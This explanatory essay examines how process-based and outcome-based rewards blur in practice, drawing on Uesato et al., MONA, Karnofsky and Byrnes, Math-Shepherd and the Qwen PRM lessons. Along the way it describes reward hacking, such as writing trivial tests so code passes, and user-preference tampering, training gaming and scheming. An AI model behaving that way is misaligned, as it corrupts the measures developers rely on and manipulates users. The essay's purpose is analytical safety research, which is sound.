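# The blurry line between process-based and outcome-based rewards in practice

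## What process-based and outcome-based rewards are

Process-based and outcome-based rewards are two ways of scoring an AI model's work during training. A process-based reward scores each reasoning step or action on its own merits. An outcome-based reward scores the final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test. AI safety researchers care about the difference because they expect the two kinds of reward to encourage different misbehaviour. Real training runs fit these definitions less neatly, so it is hard to tell what a given run rewarded and even harder to tell what effects the run had.

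### One maths problem

Both kinds of reward are used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, each attempt earns a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One of their problems can introduce the terms. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. How many masks does he use in two days?

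The *policy* is the model being trained. It chooses each step of a solution based on the problem and the steps so far. The reasoning it writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. A *rollout* is one completed attempt, which may start from the problem or from a step partway through a solution. Because the policy chooses with some randomness, trainers can draw many different rollouts of the same problem; Uesato and colleagues usually drew 96. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase, and the *grader* is whatever produces that number. A grader can be a program, a person, a language model instructed to judge, or a *reward model*, which is a second model trained to give scores.

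One of the policies correctly calculated that three outings at two masks each make six masks a day. Its next step was nonsensical, stating that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". It then multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

An outcome-based reward gives this rollout full credit because a short program compares its answer, 12, with the reference answer and finds a match. With a process-based reward, a person reads the steps, accepts the first and rejects the second, and the rejected step earns little or nothing regardless of the final answer. Uesato and colleagues call a wrong step in a solution with a correct final answer a *trace error*. They acknowledge that they picked an especially bad example. Still, when they chose this policy's answers by majority vote, their raters found trace errors in about 20% of the solutions with correct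 final answers. That estimate depends heavily on rater agreement, falling to 8% if both raters had to object and rising to 32% if one objection was enough.

Training can be outcome-based even when the model writes out its reasoning. Every policy in the comparison wrote out its steps, including those rewarded only for the final answer. Scoring the steps does not guarantee that training is process-based either because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a person rating a step may be judging the step itself or deferring to the eventual outcome.

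Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models, both language models that output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a solution. The two differ in the labels they learn from. For the *outcome reward model* (ORM), the label on every step records whether the solution's final answer is correct, so every step of the mask solution counts as correct, including the one about two days in a day. For the *process reward model* (PRM), the label after each step records whether the steps so far are correct. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for deciding this, so they asked people to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable unless the solver undoes it. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect.

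A policy that maximises the score from an outcome reward model (ORM) picks whichever step looks most likely to end in the right answer, while one that maximises the score from a process reward model (PRM) picks whichever step looks most likely to keep the reasoning free of mistakes. Both models score every step, so the number of scores in a solution doesn't show which kind of reward it received.

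### A spectrum, and several meanings

The framing goes back to a post that Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for Ought (2022), the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. They applied it to whole systems, not only rewards. Their spectrum runs from systems with "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps" to systems that developers optimise end to end, supervising only the final results. One of their examples of the first kind is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no track record of near-identical telescopes to rely on, but they trusted it because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules.

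Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that in practice "most systems will likely end up somewhere in between" process-based and outcome-based. One example is a system that answers questions by searching the web. An outcome-based version is one neural network that learns to turn questions into answers. A process-based version has separate networks that write search queries, pull out relevant extracts and condense long answers, and each learns its own job from human demonstrations or feedback. An in-between version trains the query-writing network to produce whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers, while the other networks are still trained as in the process-based version.

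They also did not expect a middle ground between process-based and outcome-based rewards to be stable. Someone who measures a system's overall quality can nearly always improve it by tuning the components to that measure, and the components then gradually lose the separate meanings that made them easy to inspect.

Other writers have since used the same words for different things. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines process supervision as feedback on each step of a chain of thought, without specifying how that feedback is produced. Holden Karnofsky took up the idea from Ought's post and from the researcher Paul Christiano, and Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Karnofsky meant by it. Karnofsky's requirement, as Byrnes reconstructs it, is that no training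 signal may pass back through any period in which the model acts on the world and the consequences play out. A model could think unobserved for five hours before proposing an email and still qualify, as long as it had no internet access or human contact during that time. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who want limits on opaque computation, would be unlikely to call that process-based. Anyone who claims that "process-based training" has a safety benefit therefore needs to say which of these properties provides it.

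### Tampering and reward hacking

The main safety argument relies on Karnofsky's property, isolation from consequences. Uesato and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly and is trained to maximise their total satisfaction. The assistant could succeed by serving the users well, or by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which would improve their later reports. The second strategy is *tampering*, which means earning reward by corrupting the way performance is measured. If users instead rated each action separately, the assistant might still happen to change their preferences, but the change would add nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not favour it.

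Let a model's successive actions earn rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the first action that makes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … largest on average, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If the first action makes the user more lenient and so raises r₂ and r₃, it gets credit for the gain. When γ is 0, only r₁ counts. The argument also requires that r₁ not depend on the action's later effects, so the source of a score matters as much as its timing.

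Uesato and colleagues argue that if developers keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering whenever they notice it, they address only the tampering that people can detect, and it is not obvious how anyone would detect a slow shift in users' preferences. Their assistant was hypothetical, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues later studied the problem in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They argue that training on user feedback gives a model an incentive to manipulate users who are vulnerable to it.

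Tampering is a special case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well, such as a reply that flatters the user's opinions. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. The paper's remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look good to the overseer in advance.

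One experiment tested MONA on a language model with a two-part programming task. The model first wrote test cases, which a second language model scored for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem. The first model then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those same tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them, so it earned a high measured reward but did poorly on proper held-out tests. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

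Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to invite this hack and told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it. The result therefore does not show how common such hacks are elsewhere. It does isolate the mechanism, because both versions received exactly the same scores, including the score for the first step. Scoring the steps was not enough to prevent the hack, which disappeared only when the test-writing received no credit for the code's later success. In a separate task about loan applications, the hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of playing the episode out.

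MONA has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected output. The model also still has a reason to mislead whoever supplies the approval. Finally, MONA keeps the model from learning good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen.

### Training gaming and scheming

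Reward hacking describes only behaviour, so a policy can do it without knowing it is being trained. *Training gaming* also describes motive. The model behaves well in training because this earns reward, not because it has the aims its developers intended. Carlsmith (2023) adds in *Scheming AIs* that such a model must understand how its training works, and compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. The engineer might enjoy good reviews for their own sake or want the raise they bring. *Scheming* is training gaming to gain something later, typically power for the model itself or for other AIs.

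Training gaming is hard to recognise because a model that games its training may do exactly what its developers hoped for. Even explicit reasoning can be ambiguous. In one case on OpenAI's alignment blog, a model referred to both an evaluation and a training environment, which made it hard to tell whether it was gaming its training or was only aware of being tested. In a separate case, a model wrote openly about maximising its reward and wanting to pass, but it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

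Process-based reward can shorten the period over which a model benefits from gaming its training. Carlsmith imagines training in which rewards depend on what happens up to a month after an action. A model that wanted reward would then have a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that could succeed within the month. He also suspects that such long periods make scheming more likely, because the model practices reasoning about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition "very hazy". Under strict process-based feedback, trainers never look at an action's outcomes, so a takeover next week would not affect the reward for today's step.

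This removes one incentive to scheme, but a model could still scheme for other reasons. Carlsmith sees a risk in rewarding short-term behaviour according to how well it seems to serve a long-term goal. If the training works, it produces a model that cares about the long term, and the trainers' forecasts may be too noisy to show which long-term goal it has acquired. Byrnes accepts that isolation from consequences stops training from reinforcing real-world grabs for power. He still expects a capable model to acquire preferences about the future, because predicting what an auditor will approve of involves predicting the future, and he thinks those preferences could go unnoticed until the model faces a situation unlike any in training. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues more broadly that two traditions of reward design lead to scheming, only one of which writes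 the hoped-for outcome into the reward.

### The inference in question

Knowing that a model misbehaved and that its developers trained it on outcomes isn't enough to show that outcome training is to blame, although the tampering argument lends support to that conclusion. In the programming task, a model with step scores also hacked its reward. It is also often unclear whether a model was trained on outcomes, because three common practices blur what that means. Developers can score a step by how often rollouts from that step reach the correct final answer (a *Monte Carlo step label*), so the reward for steps is based entirely on outcomes. A language model that grades final answers may also read the chain of thought, and the quality of the reasoning may affect the grade. And people who choose the better of two responses may be reacting to the result, to how the model reached it, or to both.

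## What to record about a reward instead of its label

"Process-based" and "outcome-based" each bundle together several facts about a reward, and those facts can vary separately. Someone who knows only the label can't tell which misbehaviour the reward might encourage. It is more useful to record the answers to four questions:

1. What did the grader score: a whole response, a reasoning step or an action?
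2. What could the grader see? It might have the reasoning, an answer key or the later results.
3. Which standard did the grader apply: "is this step right?" or "does it lead to success?"
4. How far back does the score reach when training decides which earlier steps to reinforce? This distance is the reward's *credit horizon*.

### How the label misled a careful reader

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes process-based systems as ones whose reward depends on whether people approve of their plans and is "rarely or never based on the actual outcomes they achieve". In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains how he misread the idea. He pictured an AI working out how to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks and prints its first step,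 which is to list the existing technical approaches, then thinks again and prints a sub-step, and so on. Occasionally an auditor picks a printout and judges it, and training uses the judgement.

In Karnofsky's version of process-based rewards, as Byrnes came to understand it, the AI is cut off from the outside world while it thinks. The auditor judges a proposed step without carrying it out, and the judgement applies only to what the AI did since finishing the previous step. Karnofsky cared about whether the auditor could see the results of carrying out a step and how far back the auditor's score reached, and his proposal doesn't rely on a limit to the AI's hidden thinking. Byrnes had guessed that it must rely on such a limit without saying so. He took the selling point to be that people could see what the AI was doing, and objected that each printout is itself the outcome of thinking that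 nobody sees, which made the name "almost a shell game".

During their exchange, Byrnes suggested a spectrum based on how long the AI works between inspections. Near one end, a person checks every word fragment that the language model GPT-3 outputs. Near the other, an AI agent acts freely for three days, and the person then checks their bank account for extra money. Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, agreed that the interval matters but called it "a different distinction". His own distinction was whether training is based on a goal being achieved or on a step seeming well reasoned to someone who doesn't know how it turned out. The bank account example changes both, since the inspections are further apart and the inspector sees a result.

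### What the grader scored and what it could see

If the grader scored "steps", the record needs a definition of a step, because people divide work into steps in different ways. Uesato and colleagues count each line of a written solution as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. By their definition, even a solution with many lines is a single step if the policy writes it without outside help and receives a score only at the end.

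Byrnes asked Karnofsky how many steps it would be if he sat on his couch brainstorming for an hour and then wrote down a plan. Byrnes suspected that "step" had two meanings. It could be any stretch of work that ends in something an auditor can inspect, or a piece of work too small to contain dangerous planning. Karnofsky replied that he didn't mean the second. He hoped only that training would not reinforce dangerous behaviour, even if the AI had the opportunity for it.

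Byrnes then described a case in which an auditor reinforces a hack by approving a sensible step. The AI in his lidar example now has unmonitored internet access, and it breaks into a website to read a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs. With the textbook's help, it proposes to begin by comparing what existing lidar units cost to make, and the auditor rates this highly. The auditor scores only the proposal, but the training update also reinforces the work behind it, including the break-in. Karnofsky answered that trainers could stop the AI from browsing while it generates the alternative steps that an auditor compares. That fix depends on what the AI can do within a step, so a record of the reward should include where each step starts and ends and what the AI can do during it.

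The record should also state exactly what the grader could see. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's whole solution, so the people labelling the steps knew the correct answer and could see whether the model had reached it. Karnofsky's auditor, by contrast, must not know the results. Byrnes points out that such an auditor may lack other information too. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. This might be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from many similar proposals that would achieve nothing.

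When the judgement is made also matters. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the same people score an AI's code twice, first by how it looks before they run it and then by what it does when they run it. Only the second score can depend on the program's behaviour.

### Which standard the grader applied

The information a grader has doesn't determine the criterion it applies. Ought's post on process supervision describes an imaginary AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. In the outcome-based version, trainers optimise for decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by business returns. In the process-based version, the AI imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Presumably the supervisor also wants decisions that make money, so the criterion in both versions is whether a decision leads to success. They differ in whether the grader has seen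 the returns or has to forecast them.

Human step labels can mix process and outcome standards. Uesato and colleagues caution that a person who scores intermediate steps may be evaluating the steps themselves or deferring to an evaluation of their results. Their own annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it, so they had to consider both the step itself and where it led.

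The raters also found these instructions harder to apply when the final answer was correct. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole reasoning in such solutions was right, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. On the training data, which came from problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong, kappa for finding the first mistake was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues consider that figure slightly too high because they had already removed the least consistent raters. They think agreement was lower on solutions with correct answers because errors in them can be subtle, while wrong answers usually come with a clear-cut mistake.

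Some disagreements had little to do with reasoning. In one problem about two friends catching sea animals, the model correctly calculated a total of 32. An annotator marked the solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer, though Uesato and colleagues would have accepted it. A reward built from that label would have been called process supervision but would have penalised formatting.

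### How far back the score reaches

The credit horizon is a property of the training algorithm, so even a complete description of the grader leaves it open. Suppose that a response has T steps and that step k earns the reward rₖ. Reinforcement learning then strengthens step t according to this total:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ, with k running from t to T.

This is the discounted sum from the tampering argument, extended from the first action to any step. When γ is 1, a step receives full credit for every later reward. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of its value. When γ is 0, Gₜ equals rₜ.

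The face-mask solution has three steps: the sound calculation of six masks a day, the nonsensical line that arrives at 12, and the final answer. A program that checks the answer gives them rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If γ is 1, each step has a total of 1, so training strengthens the nonsense as much as the sound calculation before it. If γ is 0, the totals are 0, 0 and 1, so training strengthens only the line that states the answer, and the outcome reward would teach the policy almost nothing about how to reason.

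The horizon also changes what human step labels encourage. Suppose a human reader gives a 1 to each of the three steps in another solution. If γ is 0, each step has a total of 1, but if γ is 1, the totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the first step gains by making the later steps easier to approve. This is why writing trivial tests increased the total reward in Farquhar and colleagues' programming task.

Even with a short credit horizon, results can enter the reward. If the trainer computes a step's own score by playing the task out to the end, rₜ already contains the result, and setting γ to 0 can't remove it. Hacking returned this way in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task.

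Some algorithms have no γ. Uesato and colleagues generated many solutions, kept the good ones and trained the policy to imitate them. When they selected by final answer, the policy imitated every line of a kept solution, which works much like γ = 1. When they selected with their process reward model, they treated each step as a separate episode: the policy proposed 96 versions of the next step, they kept the highest-scoring one, and the policy continued from there. Whether a step was kept depended only on its own score, much like γ = 0. Switching methods therefore changed both the grader and the credit horizon.

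### One faulty step, five graders

The table shows how much the verdicts of five kinds of grader can differ on the nonsensical second line of the face-mask solution, assuming that any score for the whole response passes back to that line in full (γ = 1). The verdicts of the answer check and the human reader follow from the rules that Uesato and colleagues used. The other three are invented for illustration.

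| Grader | What it scores | What it sees | Standard | Verdict on the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Whole response | Final answer and answer key | Do the answers match? | 1 out of 1 |
| Human step label | Each step | Problem, reference solution and whole response | Is the information right, and can the solver still succeed? | 0 out of 1 |
| Monte Carlo step label | Each step | Final answers of rollouts from that step, and answer key | How often does the step lead to the right answer? | 1.0 (invented) |
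| Language-model judge with answer key | Whole response | Problem, whole response and answer key | Whatever its instructions ask for | 10 or 4 out of 10 (invented) |
| Pairwise preference | One whole response against another | Problem and both responses | Whatever the person values | Win or loss (invented) |

The human reader rejects the line because a day does not contain two days. Only the part of the instructions about incorrect information justifies this verdict. A reader who asked only whether the policy could still reach the right answer would have to accept the line, because the policy does so immediately, without undoing anything.

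A Monte Carlo step label measures how often rollouts from a step reach the correct answer, which is close to that narrower question. Suppose a trainer samples eight rollouts after the sound first step and six end in 12, for a score of 0.75. The trainer then samples eight more after the nonsensical step. The text already states that Tyrion uses 12 masks every two days, so a rollout only has to copy the number, and all eight succeed. These counts are invented, but they show how the Monte Carlo label can agree with the answer check, contradict the human reader, and rank the nonsensical step above the correct calculation. Someone who recorded only that "every step received a score" would put this reward in the same category as the human labels.

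Such conflicts should be uncommon in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that incorrect steps in maths problems are unlikely to lead to the correct final answer, so rollouts from a step that a reader would reject usually succeed less often. They expect the two standards to differ more in other domains, where undesirable behaviour such as manipulating users can help to produce a highly rated outcome.

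The judge's score depends on its instructions. The same judge might award 10 out of 10 if instructed to compare the final answer with the key, but 4 if instructed to mark the reasoning and use the key as a reference. It has the answer key in both cases, so its access to the key doesn't show whether it applied an outcome standard.

With pairwise preference, the verdict also depends on the other response. Suppose the rival solution says that six masks a day for two days makes 12. A person will probably prefer the rival, and training will discourage the whole face-mask solution, including its sound first step. If the rival is well written but ends in 10, the person may prefer the face-mask solution for its correct answer, and training will then reinforce the same faulty line about two days in a day that it discouraged in the first case.

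### Whether a spectrum would be enough

A defender of the labels could reply that nobody intended them as a strict either-or. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed a spectrum in their post for Ought, and a single scale is easier to use than four answers. A scale can also work well, as when Uesato and colleagues list related training methods from most outcome-based to most process-based. Their order is easy to follow because the task and the starting model stay largely the same. The answers to the four questions also partly depend on each other. For instance, a program that receives only the final answer can't judge whether an earlier step was right.

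Rewards can't be ranked on a single scale from process-based to outcome-based, because the order depends on what someone is worried about. Suppose that for one reward, people read and label every line of a model's reasoning, and γ is 1, so earlier actions get full credit for later scores. For another, the model thinks unobserved for five hours, an auditor scores its proposal without knowing how it will turn out, and only actions from those five hours get credit for the score. Someone worried about nonsensical reasoning would call the first reward more process-based, because the auditor never reads the reasoning. Someone worried about early actions that make later scores easier to earn would call the second more process-based, because the first gives such actions full credit for those later scores. Both would be using a recognised meaning of the term.

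Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be up to 16 combinations. Ranking them on a single scale would require deciding how much a shorter credit horizon should count compared with, say, a grader who reads the reasoning. Karnofsky separated two of these properties in his original post, listing "myopic" systems, which don't plan many steps ahead, apart from process-based ones.

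Four answers take more work to collect than one label, and the training code may not contain them all. Uesato and colleagues observe that the procedure that supplies the training data "often will not be fully described by code". The code may show that a human grader's score entered training after each step, but not what the grader saw or was told to look for. A useful record therefore includes the rating instructions and a copy of what the grader saw. If nobody kept these, it should list the grader's view and standard as unknown.

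## Checking where step rewards come from

A reward can score every step of a solution without anyone having judged the steps. Human step labels are expensive because raters have to follow the mathematics, so developers often derive the labels from final answers instead. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing this that many developers have since adopted. Anyone who finds "step rewards" in the description of a training run should check whether the scores came from this method, a later method based on it, or people.

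### How an answer key becomes a step label

The recipe needs maths problems with known answers. A language model writes solutions, and a program splits each solution into steps. For each step, a language model called the *completer* receives the problem and the solution through that step. It writes N different continuations, each ending in a final answer. A program then compares those answers with the answer key, without anyone checking whether the step itself is right.

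Let aⱼ be the answer that continuation j reaches, and let A be the answer in the key. Shao and colleagues give two rules for turning the comparisons into a label yᵢ for step i:

Hard label: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = A for at least one of the N continuations, and 0 otherwise

Soft label: yᵢ = (number of continuations with aⱼ = A) ÷ N

The invented scores of 0.75 for the sound first step and 1 for the nonsensical second step in the face-mask problem are soft labels. The hard label is 1 for both steps.

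Shao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and set N to 8. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K, the grade-school set that Uesato and colleagues also used, and 270,000 solutions to harder competition problems from MATH. They then trained a PRM on the hard labels so that it could score new solutions without further rollouts. The PRM classifies each step as "has potential" or "no potential", which are more accurate names than "correct" and "incorrect" would be.

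Writing N continuations for every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation by looking only for the first mistake. The completer starts from the middle of a solution with a wrong final answer and writes eight rollouts. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution. If they all fail, it moves to the first half. For a solution in 16 pieces, four rounds of halving take 32 rollouts, whereas labelling every piece takes 128. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts and starts later searches from them. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels using OmegaPRM and 200,000 using the older method. They acknowledge that OmegaPRM still needs an answer key, which limits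 it to tasks that have one.

### Why γ = 0 does not remove the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a *value function* gives the reward that a model can expect from a given point onwards. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the value of a partial solution is the probability of getting there:

V(i) = probability that the completer reaches A, given the problem and steps 1 to i

The soft label estimates V(i) from N samples, and the hard label records whether any of those samples succeeded. Shao and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which describes a value function in words. The PRM that Uesato and colleagues trained instead estimates whether the steps so far are correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that both kinds of model are called "process reward models".

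The source of the step rewards affects the credit horizon. If rₜ comes from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, it is roughly V(t), a forecast of the final result, so rₜ still reflects the expected final result even when γ is 0.

Suppose a trainer had used Monte Carlo labels in the programming task from the MONA experiments, where the model wrote tests and then code. To score the tests, the trainer would let the model finish the task eight times and count how often the code passed them. Code would pass trivial tests almost every time, so trivial tests would get nearly full marks even with γ at 0. The labels would bring back the incentive to write trivial tests, which the short credit horizon was supposed to remove.

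This hack isn't possible in maths problems, because the answer key exists before the model starts and no step can change it. The rollouts are also only text, so they don't affect the world before the step is labelled. A Monte Carlo label in maths can therefore use an outcome standard and still meet Karnofsky's demand for isolation from consequences, unless the rollouts can use tools that affect the world.

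Once the last step of a solution states the final answer, every continuation from the completer gives that same answer. The hard and soft labels are then both 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as for an ORM.

Monte Carlo labels also depend on which model completes the solution. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that the labels estimate the completing model's potential to reach the answer, which can differ a great deal from the correctness of the step. A stronger model may reach the answer from a step where a weaker one fails, so the same step can get different labels.

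### How often the labels are wrong

A hard label can be wrong in both directions. If each continuation reaches the right answer with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of N does so is

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With N = 8, a wrong step that the completer repairs 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled "correct". A correct step in a problem so hard that the completer finishes it only 5% of the time has a lower chance, 34% (1 − 0.95⁸).

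Extra continuations help the correct step, but they help the wrong step too:

| Continuations per step (N) | Wrong step, repaired 10% of the time | Correct step, completed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 8 | 57% | 34% |
| 16 | 81% | 56% |
| 32 | 97% | 81% |

Soft labels don't solve the problem either. With enough continuations, they settle at 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the correct one, so the wrong step scores higher. A stricter hard rule that requires at least two successes out of eight cuts the wrong step's chance of passing to 19%, but it also cuts the correct step's to 6%.

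These probabilities are illustrative, but Ding and colleagues found both kinds of error in practice. They had four open models act as completers on solutions in which people had already marked the first mistake. A completer placed the mistake too early when it failed to finish from correct steps, usually on a problem it rarely solved from scratch. It placed the mistake too late when it repaired the first error and failed only after more errors had built up. For the more capable Qwen model, these late placements were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

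Binary search can push a late placement of the first mistake even later. Suppose the first mistake in a 16-piece solution is in the fifth piece, and the completer repairs it 10% of the time when it starts from the eighth. At least one of eight rollouts then has a 57% chance of succeeding, and if one does, OmegaPRM moves on to the second half and never returns to the fifth piece. Luo and colleagues reduce such errors by sampling 32 rollouts from the start of each problem and dropping problems where all of them succeed or all fail, but a problem that the model solves 5% of the time still has an 81% chance of being kept.

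### The case for Monte Carlo labels

The labels can still be useful if errors like these are rare enough. Shao and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels matched their labels 86% of the time when N was 4. Two earlier automatic methods, which compared steps with reference solutions, matched 61% to 76% of the time. Agreement fell when N rose above 4. They suspect false positives were the cause, which fits the arithmetic above.

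The 86% agreement is weaker evidence about the training data than it looks. The completer in this check had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the one that labelled the training set, and N was 4 instead of 8. All 160 steps came from grade-school problems, and a sample that small has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The completer also produced worse labels when Shao and colleagues removed the test problems from its own training data, so agreement may be lower on unfamiliar problems.

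The labels also worked as a training signal. Shao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a reward from their PRM at the end of each step. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with a single ORM reward at the end of the response. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the ORM. A second model, LLaMA2-7B, also improved more with the PRM than with the ORM on both sets.

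All of these figures count correct final answers. A reward that forecasts final answers should improve them, and could do so without making the reasoning sounder. One of the paper's examples has the same limitation. In an exam problem about an arithmetic sequence, the ORM gave 0.84 to a solution with an early algebra mistake and 0.73 to a correct solution. The Monte Carlo PRM gave the mistaken step only 0.53, against 0.85 for the corresponding step of the correct solution. But the mistake led to a wrong final answer, so an accurate reward would score the step low whether it measured the soundness of the reasoning or the chance of a correct final answer.

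### Two tests that disagree

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this problem while building its own PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), the team trained PRMs on labels from Monte Carlo estimates, from a language model prompted to check each step, and from people, then tested them in two ways.

The first test was *best-of-8*. A policy writes eight solutions to a problem, the PRM scores every step, and the solution with the highest product of step scores is selected. The metric is how often the selected solution has the correct final answer, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

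The second was ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions by various language models to problems from four sets, ranging from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. People marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. A PRM has to give the same verdict. If e is its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and c its accuracy on solutions without one, its score on each set is

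F1 = 2ec ÷ (e + c)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, c and e. A PRM that marks every solution as correct gets c = 100% and e = 0%, so its F1 is 0.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, data from Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
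| Monte Carlo, data from Shao and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the Qwen team's own data scored highest on best-of-8, followed by the PRM trained on the judge's labels for that data, then the one trained on human labels. This order was reversed on ProcessBench, but the PRM trained on the older Math-Shepherd data came last on both tests.

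The best-of-8 scores differ by at most 1.6 percentage points, and none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The ProcessBench gaps are much larger. The human labels come from OpenAI's public PRM800K set, which covers different solutions, so only the comparison between the judge's labels and the team's own Monte Carlo labels uses the same solutions. In that comparison, the Monte Carlo labels give better results on GSM8K and much worse results on Omni-MATH. This helps reconcile the two papers, because Shao and colleagues checked their labels on grade-school steps, where the Monte Carlo method works best.

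Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the tests to trace errors. They had people check solutions with correct final answers, and many contained flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems. A PRM that gives such solutions low scores may lose points on best-of-8, while one that gives them high scores gains points. ProcessBench also includes some of these solutions. On those from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake in 1.2% of cases, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on human labels.

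Zhang and colleagues also looked at where PRMs put their lowest score, because that score largely determines which solution is chosen. In four publicly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. They conclude that these models had drifted towards scoring outcomes. That is plausible, but the lowest score could also come last if a PRM estimates whether *all the steps so far* are correct, because its scores should then fall as mistakes accumulate.

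Another experiment supports their conclusion more directly. For PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score alone picked better answers than the product or minimum of all the steps' scores. For PRMs with labels from people or from the judge, the last score did worse. This pattern would be expected if Monte Carlo PRMs are value functions, since the last estimate already takes the whole solution into account.

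### What a consensus filter removes

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sources of labels with a *consensus filter*, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agree on where the first mistake is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

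As a side effect, the filter removes solutions in which bad reasoning does no harm to the final answer. It discards the face-mask solution, for example, because Monte Carlo labeling marks no step as wrong but a competent judge would. A PRM would need such solutions in its training data to learn the difference between a process standard and an outcome standard.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on a larger filtered set, and it averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. Although the filter discards many examples of trace errors, the PRM learned to recognise them, finding the mistake in 56% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers and flawed reasoning. Its training labels still came partly from final answers, and calling them "process labels" without qualification would hide this.

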